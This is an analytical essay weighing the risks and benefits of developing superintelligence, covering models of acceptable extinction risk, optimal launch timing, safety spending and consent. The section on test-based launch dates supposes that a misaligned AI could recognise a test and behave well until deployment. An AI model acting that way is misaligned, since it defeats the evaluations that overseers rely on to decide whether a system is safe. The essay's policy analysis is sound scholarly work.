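None of these benefits required superintelligence, so a ban limited to superintelligence would not have prevented them. But GPT-4 exceeds the training limit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty. If the treaty had been in force in 2022, Khanmigo could not have launched on that model without an exemption.

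Rentosertib is Aguirre's best example because specialised programs were enough to get the drug this far, and medicine is where people hope AI will help most. But it is only one drug, and it may fail.

The case for general models in education is weaker than the table suggests. Oreopoulos and Low note that older mathematics software, with no conversational AI, usually raised achievement by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations in experiments. The Tennessee result falls within that range. The Sierra Leone result is higher, but its margin of error covers that whole range. Schools might lose little if they had only specialised programs.

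In mathematics, by contrast, general models have overtaken specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A year later general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. General models have since solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If biology follows the same pattern, general models will soon outperform specialised programs there too.

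AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to biology. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, and a model can practise on millions of problems whose answers a computer can verify. Biologists have to test their ideas on cells, animals and finally people. Where experiments limit the pace of research, a much more intelligent system would have less of an advantage over a good specialised one.

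Past benefits also can't show what a superintelligence would contribute, because nobody has built one. The treatments Bostrom hopes for, such as ones that restore old people to youthful health, might require a superintelligence, or researchers with good tools might develop them without one a few decades later.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

A fair comparison of specialised programs and general models in medicine would need many drugs. Researchers could take a large group of candidates from each and compare how many pass Phase 2, where companies usually get their first good evidence of whether a drug works. If rentosertib succeeds, it will show that specialised programs can produce a useful drug, but not that they can produce most of the drugs people need. If it fails, that will show little, because most drugs fail. A comparison that started in 2027 would probably not have results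 until the 2030s, too late to help anyone who has to decide about a ban now.

Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents would be much quicker to test. Researchers could have the same general model attempt the same problems in two ways, either working alone until it had an answer or stopping regularly for a person to choose the next step. They could start with mathematics, because OpenAI has already assembled about 4,000 problems and computers can check many of the proofs. Carlsmith's worry would look exaggerated if the supervised model solved nearly as many problems without taking up too much of the mathematicians' time. If it solved only a fraction as many, giving up autonomy would be a substantial loss, at least in mathematics.

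It is harder to test whether people need superintelligence without building one, but each new generation of models provides some evidence. Suppose the models of 2027 and 2028 are far more capable, yet doctors get no more good drug candidates from them than from earlier models, because laboratories and trials can't keep up. Patients would then lose little from stopping short of superintelligence for as long as those bottlenecks lasted. If each generation instead finds treatments that the previous one didn't, and those treatments work in people, supporters of a ban would find it harder to argue that tools are enough and would have to rely on the size of the risk.

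## How much risk the benefits could justify

Anyone who argues from the size of the risk has to say how large a risk would be too large. In two models of whether to build advanced AI, the maximum acceptable risk ranges from under 2% to 97%. Most of the gap comes from which benefits the models include. In these models, extra wealth justifies very little risk of extinction, whereas much longer lives could justify a great deal.

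### Jones's rule for when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that people can switch on, and their only decision is how long to run it. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. When people switch it off, the growth and the danger both stop, and they keep the standard of living they have reached.

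Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Suppose consumption has reached c, which gives each person a utility of u(c). A little more time with the AI on raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g · c · u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. It also carries a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. People should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

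g · c · u′(c) = δ · u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ · c · u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. Estimates for the United States put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

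The dollar value people place on their lives rises as they get richer, because an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on their risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1 (economists call this log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, utility is bounded, meaning that no amount of consumption can raise it above a certain level. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that infinite consumption would bring.

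Jones works out the results for an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year:

| Yearly risk of extinction (δ) | Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0 |

When δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, v is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With a γ of 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

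When the yearly risk δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on. Switching it on is justified only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, whatever γ is.

Jones describes his two values of δ as completely made up, yet doubling δ changes the model's result from accepting a one-in-three risk to human existence to accepting none. His growth rate is also generous. It is five times the long-run American rate, and economists have so far found little effect of AI on productivity. If AI added only 3% a year, the highest tolerable yearly risk would be 0.5%. Jones also assumes that consumption would not grow at all without AI, which makes AI look more valuable than it is.

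### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's more detailed model removes that last assumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Society can either adopt AI permanently, which carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, or never adopt it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
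|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If utility is bounded, even infinite wealth is hardly better than 10% growth, because people are already close to the upper limit. If utility is exactly logarithmic, it has no upper limit, so any chance of infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

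Halving the death rate has a far larger effect. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the two can be compared directly, and the ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the value of extra years. In this model, each future year counts about 2% less than the one before, 1% for discounting and 1% for deaths, so the whole future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If the death rate halves, the combined rate falls to 1.5% and the future is worth about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

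The model assumes that deaths fall at once, which is unrealistic given how long drugs take to reach patients. But a delay changes the result less than one might expect. If the death rate halved only after ten years, the same arithmetic would still justify a risk of about 21%. The result depends much more on whether AI would halve the death rate at all.

### Bostrom's rule for building or never building

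Bostrom, in the 2026 paper on optimal timing, leaves wealth aside at first and counts only years of life. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly death rate of roughly 0.07%. If superintelligence gave everyone that rate permanently, remaining life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose that building it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Building lengthens expected life if:

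(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below 33%.

A more general version allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and with it, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life in each case. Building is worthwhile if:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

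The paper later introduces discounting, with a middle value of 3% a year, and risk aversion about length of life. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than additional ones. Applying each of these to the choice between building and never building gives the following limits on acceptable risk:

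| Assumption | Success gives 60 years | 80 years | 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| Years after success are twice as good | 67% | 75% | 99% |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 23% | 44% |
| Moderate risk aversion about lifespan | 26% | 40% | 93% |

The 97% figure is therefore sensitive to its assumptions. A fairly ordinary discount rate cuts it by more than half, because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they hardly count. The risk-aversion row uses a value that Bostrom takes from health economics. Researchers in that field study choices about ordinary lifespans, so that value may not describe how people feel about living for a thousand years.

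Bostrom and Jones disagree less than their best-known numbers suggest. For a doubling of life expectancy, the highest justifiable risk is 23% by Bostrom's formula with a 3% discount rate and 25% by Jones's arithmetic. The formulas are the same except that one includes extra wealth and the other includes quality of life. The best-known numbers differ more because Bostrom considers much longer lives and starts by counting every year equally.

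### People now alive, or everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's calculation is based on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the interests of everyone who might live in the future, even though today's decisions will determine whether they exist. Both views count the lives that extinction would cut short, but extinction is far worse on an impersonal view because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

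Bostrom himself made the case for the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A very advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people. By the paper's most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades would waste only a minute fraction of what extinction would. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

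The same paper contains an early version of the 2026 argument. Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the new technology arrives, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

Jones's position is harder to classify because the richer model includes people not yet born but discounts the future. If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk, since there is more to lose. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk of adopting an AI that brings infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because many future generations would live longer too.

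This result depends on the choice being now or never. Jones compares adopting AI immediately with a world in which the death rate never improves. If people could get the same medicine fifty years later at a much lower risk, future generations would lose very little by waiting and have a much better chance of existing. The impersonal view is therefore a poor argument for accepting a large risk today, and also for a permanent ban if the ban would keep humanity from ever achieving most of what it could.

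Readers of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong argued about whether a person-affecting view is a reasonable basis for public decisions. One called it sociopathic because, under it, human extinction is acceptable as long as everyone now alive does well out of the gamble. Another pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that most people put their own family's welfare ahead of distant descendants. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct, only as one element that a more complete ethics might include. He added that governments often leave later generations with large debts, and behave more as if they served current citizens than all possible future people. This is probably true, but governments also plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for hundreds of years, and they can care less about distant generations without being indifferent to whether there are any.

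A modest concern for the future changes the acceptable risk less than either side tends to assume. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, and that humanity would otherwise survive without superintelligence. If success brings 60 years of life, the acceptable risk falls from 33% to 20%. If it brings 1,400 years, the risk falls only from 97% to 94%. To lower that second figure below 10%, people would have to value humanity's survival as much as more than 12,000 years of their own lives. Bostrom's conclusion for very long lives fails only if people care about future generations a great deal, as they do on the impersonal view.

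Even the impersonal view may not support caution as clearly as it seems to. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the usual argument that the loss of future generations outweighs any harm that delay does to people now alive. A strict utilitarian might question the assumption that the future has to be human. If an AI that killed everyone went on to create vast numbers of happy conscious beings, total happiness might not fall. Most people would still consider this outcome a catastrophe, which suggests that they care partly about the survival of humanity in particular.

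### Weak inputs and missing outcomes

These thresholds are useful only when compared with the actual risk, which nobody knows. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. With a γ of 2 or 3, those estimates are roughly at or above the risk that 10% growth could justify, but well below the risk that halving the death rate could justify. For a researcher with a typical estimate, the decision therefore depends on whether AI would lengthen lives. Ball's figure of 0.01% is within every threshold in both tables, while Tegmark's figure of over 90%, if it refers to extinction, exceeds nearly all of them.

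Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Some people skip the modelling and state the largest risk they would accept. Scott Aaronson has named 2%, because humanity faces many other threats that AI might help to prevent. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A limit has to cover all of AI development, as Jones's does by adding up the yearly risks.

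Bostrom's model depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend life and that nothing else would. Another reader on LessWrong complained that the paper never estimates how likely ordinary biotechnology is to do the same. Under the model's formula, if medicine without superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to 80 years, and superintelligence would still raise it to 1,400, the acceptable risk would fall only to 94%. But if both could raise it only to 80 years, superintelligence would offer no extra years, and no risk would be worth taking for the sake of longer life. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence, but observes that progress has been slow.

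Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. They would accept much less risk, particularly on behalf of the young. Bostrom thinks that people find this view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. The paper cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

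The calculation also leaves out anything worse than death. One of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong thought that a partial success at alignment might leave most people in inescapable servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Suppose such a life would last 1,400 years and be as bad as a good one would be good. Each percentage point of servitude would then lower the acceptable risk of extinction by two points, because it would replace one point of success and cancel out another. If the chance of servitude were 30%, the acceptable risk of extinction would drop from 97% to 37%, and if it were 49%, no risk of extinction would be acceptable. Another reader replied that masters would have no economic use for slaves when machines did everything better. The critic answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. Either way, the acceptable risk depends on who would control the AI, which the basic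 formula ignores.

### Nobody has agreed to the gamble

Häggström begins with a family in a taxi. A drawbridge ahead is starting to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask them, whereas the companies developing advanced AI have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

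In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. Häggström accepts that this right can't be extended directly to a project that affects the whole world, because one person's refusal would stop it, and such a rule would have blocked most technological progress. He wants collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

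No existing institution could hold such a vote, and voters might well say no. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, but few Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted companies to develop superhuman AI the way they would any other product.

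A defender of development can answer that a ban also imposes a risk without consent. A patient with a fatal disease might gladly take a gamble that healthy voters refuse, and would die because of their decision. Either choice overrides somebody, but a ban denies the patient a chance at a cure that does not yet exist, while development might kill people who wanted no part in the gamble and whose lives were otherwise secure.

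Under Jones's stopping rule, people's interests can differ widely. With a γ of 2 and 10% growth, someone with the average American's consumption should reject any AI whose yearly risk exceeds 1.7%. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, and the limit is 4%. For someone who consumes twice as much, the limit is below 0.8%. An AI with a yearly risk of 3% would be worth running for the poorer person and far too dangerous for the richer one, but the same decision applies to both. A global majority vote would give poor people much more say than they have now, since the companies and governments making the decision are mostly in rich countries. The majority might accept more risk than Häggström would like.

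Consent is also the one objection that better numbers can't remove. If a company knew that its AI model would double everyone's expected lifespan at a 10% risk of extinction, people could still object that the choice was not the company's to make. Both models also treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is 10% in either case. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify lower limits on risk.

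### Paying to make the risk smaller

The danger is fixed in both models, but in reality people can spend money to lower it. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should spend on reducing the danger. At a value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. The country gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

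The result depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones's central case starts from a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that reducible risk. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on AI safety every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This gives no weight to future generations. If people gave some weight to a future population the size of today's, the figure would rise to 29.5%.

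Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of output, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Even 1% would be more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford business school article (Gilson, 2026), and Jones thinks the right figure is far above current spending. However, a field with a limited number of trained researchers probably could not use so much money well, at least at first.

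Safety spending also affects whether AI is worth building. If an AI had a yearly risk of 2%, the stopping rule would say that nobody should ever switch it on. If safety work cut that risk by a third, as in Jones's central case, g/δ would rise from 5 to 7.5. With a γ of 2, it would then be worth running the AI for about two years, at a total risk of between 2% and 3%. Without the safety work, humanity would have avoided that risk by never running the AI.

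## How long it is worth waiting for safer systems

Safety work takes time, so the practical choice is usually when to launch a superintelligence. Most supporters of a ban would lift it one day. Bostrom points out that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Many people who want development to continue accept that some delay before launch could be worthwhile.

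A year of delay lets researchers make a catastrophe less likely. About 60 million people die during that year, and a successful launch might have saved some of them. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the safety gained outweighs the lives lost.

### A simplified example

The example below simplifies a model by Bostrom. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone then alive a very long life, and a failed one would kill everyone. Until the launch, people die at a yearly rate m of 2.5%, so they have an average of 40 years left. The risk of catastrophe at launch, p, starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate k as safety research advances. The example ignores the value of the years people live while they wait.

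Someone alive today benefits only if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds. The chance of both, for a launch in t years, is:

e^(−mt) · (1 − p), where p = 0.5 · e^(−kt)

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of k · p. Meanwhile people die at a rate of m, but they would have had only a 1 − p chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is m · (1 − p). Waiting stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

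k · p = m · (1 − p), which gives p = m/(m + k)

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None, since the risk is already lower |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

When progress on safety is very slow, the worthwhile wait is shorter because delay reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50% to 49.5%. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch. The delay therefore reduces the risk by half a percentage point but loses 1.25% of people who would otherwise have lived.

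Very fast progress shortens the worthwhile wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, it falls to about 3% after four years, and halving it again would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes during another year of waiting. With the same starting risk, the worthwhile wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

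Launching a few years before or after the best date makes little difference. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives each person a 50% chance of reaching the long life, and waiting nine years raises that to 64%. Waiting five or fifteen years gives 62%, and even waiting 25 years is slightly better than not waiting.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic model in Bostrom's paper also counts the years people live before the launch and allows for a few deaths afterwards, but this hardly changes the answer. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

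The starting risk matters much more. At the same rate of progress, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 5%, after eight months if it starts at 20%, and after almost 16 years if it starts at 99%. (One published figure is wrong. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but a reader on LessWrong noticed that the paper's own formula gives about 31.)

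Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time. People discount the future by 3% a year, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and people are moderately averse to gambling with their lifespans. From a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Basic model | With discounting | And better lives | And risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
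| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety improves quickly, people with quite different attitudes to time and risk should wait nearly the same length of time. But if it improves by only 1% a year, how long they should wait depends almost entirely on those attitudes.

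Discounting lengthens the wait if life after the launch would be longer but no better, because the distant extra years count for less. If life would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the improvement to start sooner. When risk falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would be no better than now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life would be twice as good.

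In these models, the best launch date can come while the system is still very dangerous. Under all three assumptions, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 21% on that date. The date is best only for people now alive, and even modest concern for later generations changes it a great deal. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch dropped from about 19% to 6%, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

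### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Safety may not improve at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can work on a real AGI, followed by a slowdown as they use up the easiest ideas.

In one scenario AGI is available immediately. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that and 2% a year from then on. The first 16 months remove nearly half of the original risk, while the following five years remove only about another eighth of it. With the same discounting, better lives and risk aversion as before, the best pause is:

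- none, if the risk starts at 1%
- just under four months, if it starts at 5%
- 16 months, if it starts at 20% or 50%
- just over six years, if it starts at 80% or more

Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods ends. The model therefore gives a good reason to wait until the burst is over, but the length of the burst is a guess. If progress of 25% a year lasted five years instead of one, the rule in the simplified example would extend the pause to more than five years for a starting risk of 50%.

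In another version the decision-maker can also make AGI arrive sooner. Suppose it would normally take five years, during which the risk would fall by 5% a year. From a starting risk of 50%, it is best to get AGI at once and then pause for 16 months, because the risk falls much faster in the months after AGI arrives than in the years before. In this scenario, hurrying is no longer best if the risk starts at 80% or more. These results are the basis of Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause, often for some months or a few years.

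This plan depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the burst would be just as productive if AGI arrived five years early, even though researchers would have had less time to develop methods and train colleagues. The second is that one decision-maker controls both the hurry and the pause. But companies that raced to AGI would probably arrive at about the same time, and each would be under pressure to launch before the others. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

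It is also unclear how much of the hurrying is still ahead. In September 2026 Amodei thought that researchers already had plenty to study in existing models. If those models are similar enough to AGI, the burst may have begun, and the same reasoning would now favour slowing down.

### Letting tests decide the date

A launch date fixed in advance cannot be adjusted for what researchers learn in the meantime. In another model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and that seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail it. They keep working until the results are good enough to launch.

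If AGI is available immediately, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years for a system that started with a 1% risk, 4.9 years for one that started at 50% and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Without tests, the best single pause for all of them is 3.9 years. Testing makes the average wait about a year longer and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster progress in later years, testing instead brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk.

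The improvement is small partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Better tests would help more, but they might also fail in a way the model leaves out. A misaligned system that recognised a test could behave well until its launch, and its good results would shorten the wait when a long one was most needed.

### Who gains from haste

Using an average death rate of 2.5% leaves out a sharp conflict of interest between old and young people. Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk, which falls by 10% with each year of waiting. By the rule in the simplified example, someone in their late eighties, who has roughly a 10% chance of dying each year, should want a launch within about three months, while a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should want to wait more than 20 years.

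Seriously ill people are in much the same position as the very old. Poor people gain from a shorter wait because their lives could improve so much. In Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 6.7 years for someone whose life would become twice as good and 4.1 years for someone whose life would become ten times as good.

Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that this narrows the gap in average remaining years of life without closing it. Their people may therefore have less reason to wait for safer systems.

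Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, though this partly depends on who counts as worst-off. If people who have already had many years of life count as fortunate, the interests of the old should get less weight. He rejects this with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment, when there is only one dose. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old merely because that child has lived for less time.

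An old person might accept a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person might want to hurry for the sake of a parent. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

The claim that haste helps the poor assumes that they would get the treatments. Another reader pointed out that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change. In that case, poor people would run the same risk of dying in a catastrophe as everyone else, with almost no prospect of a longer life. Bostrom treats who would receive the benefits as outside the paper's scope.

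### Carlsmith's case for several years of restraint

Carlsmith thinks that a death rate of 2.5% is much too high. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. The higher figure comes from treating an average of 40 remaining years as a constant yearly risk. This spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is the better measure, and in the simplified example it makes a large difference:

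| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 16 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 5.5 years |

The two longest waits are overestimates, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. But correcting the death rate strengthens the case for patience, especially when safety research is slow.

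Carlsmith also considers the survival of humanity as a whole, which delay leaves exposed to other dangers for longer. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or 10% over a century. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both this danger and all ordinary deaths, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI enough. The reduction needed ranges from 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares only about humanity's survival to 1 percentage point for someone who cares only about people now alive.

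He thinks safety research could easily meet this standard for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If a 50% risk fell by a tenth of its value every year, it would drop by more than one percentage point a year for about 15 years, and by more than a tenth of a point a year for about 37. If the risk started at 5%, it would fall by only half a point even in the first year. A half-point reduction would justify a year's delay for the sake of humanity's survival, but perhaps not for the sake of people now alive.

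For the same reason, Carlsmith criticises some supporters of restraint for talking as if a pause would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, without asking how fast the risk is falling. Some also want a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus before development resumes. If other dangers continue, waiting for near-certainty could do more harm than good.

His main doubt about a delay of several years is that the world might become more dangerous in the meantime. For example, AI short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons before anyone had developed good defences. But he doesn't expect superintelligence to make the world safe immediately. If the first years after a successful launch were still dangerous, humanity would lose less by launching later.

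How long to wait also depends on what people do with the time. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a pause that relied on them alone might have to be very long. Carlsmith would rather have AI do much of the research, which requires systems that are capable enough to help and safe enough to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to make people more intelligent would probably take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to solve the alignment problem.

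Another possibility is to copy human brains into computers, where they could think faster and in larger numbers. Carlsmith thinks this is still quite far off, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a much larger effort might speed it up considerably. A ten-year pause spent on any of these projects might achieve far more than ten years of research at the present scale, or almost nothing if the project failed. The simple models leave out this uncertainty because they assume steady yearly improvement.

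### Longer lives without superintelligence

Ordinary medicine might extend life while people waited, and LessWrong readers criticised Bostrom for not estimating how likely this is. Most of the paper's tables assume no medical progress, but it includes a case in which the death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI is available immediately and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause then rises from 16 months to just over six years, or to about 15 years if people discount the future by only 1.5%. Without a probability for such a breakthrough, readers can't tell how much it should affect the decision.

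People might have reason to wait even before the new treatments existed. Bostrom imagines doctors becoming confident that they could reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Postponing the launch for 50 years would then mean fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today. Much smaller advances would also justify a longer wait. In the simplified example, with a risk that falls by 10% a year, halving the death rate to 1.25% extends the best wait from nine years to about 15.

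Other readers suggested cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that future doctors can revive them. A 50% chance of revival would halve a person's risk of permanent death, which has the same effect as halving the death rate. Carlsmith thinks the real chance is well below 50%. Bostrom is more hopeful that present methods preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone signs up.

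Advances in AI could also raise the death rate before a launch, for instance through new biological weapons or a major war. If the rate doubled when AGI became possible, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would shrink from 16 months to under seven. Bostrom considers a sudden rise more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials and weapons don't. This argument is reasonable for the first year or two, but much weaker for a pause lasting decades.

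### Harm that cannot be undone

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a related choice, in which each sector of the economy decides when to switch to a new technology that is more productive but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. As time passes without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows.

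Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the possible damage is large and proportional to how productive the technology is, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Bostrom's models give nearly the opposite result, because greater benefits justify a shorter wait. The results differ largely because Bostrom's models cap the harm. A failed launch deprives people of the years they would otherwise have lived, however powerful the system is, while the benefits of success can keep growing. Acemoglu and Lensman also measure benefits in economic output rather than lives saved, which makes delay much less harmful.

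Their model fits the gradual spread of AI through banks, hospitals and factories better than the launch of a superintelligence. A bank can wait to see what happens to other companies that use a new system, but humanity could not learn from a superintelligence's first failure if that failure killed everyone.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies will adopt a dangerous technology too early if they don't have to pay for all the damage it might cause. The same tax or restriction on every sector would help but generally wouldn't be enough, because the potential harm is much greater in some sectors than in others.

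## Whether limits on AI concentrate power more than unrestricted development

Making developers wait until their systems are safer requires an authority that can stop them. Critics of limits fear that authority more than they fear the companies. Supporters answer that an unrestricted race could also put one company or state in charge. Both dangers are real, and which is greater depends partly on how much power the leading developers already have.

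### How concentrated the industry was in late 2026

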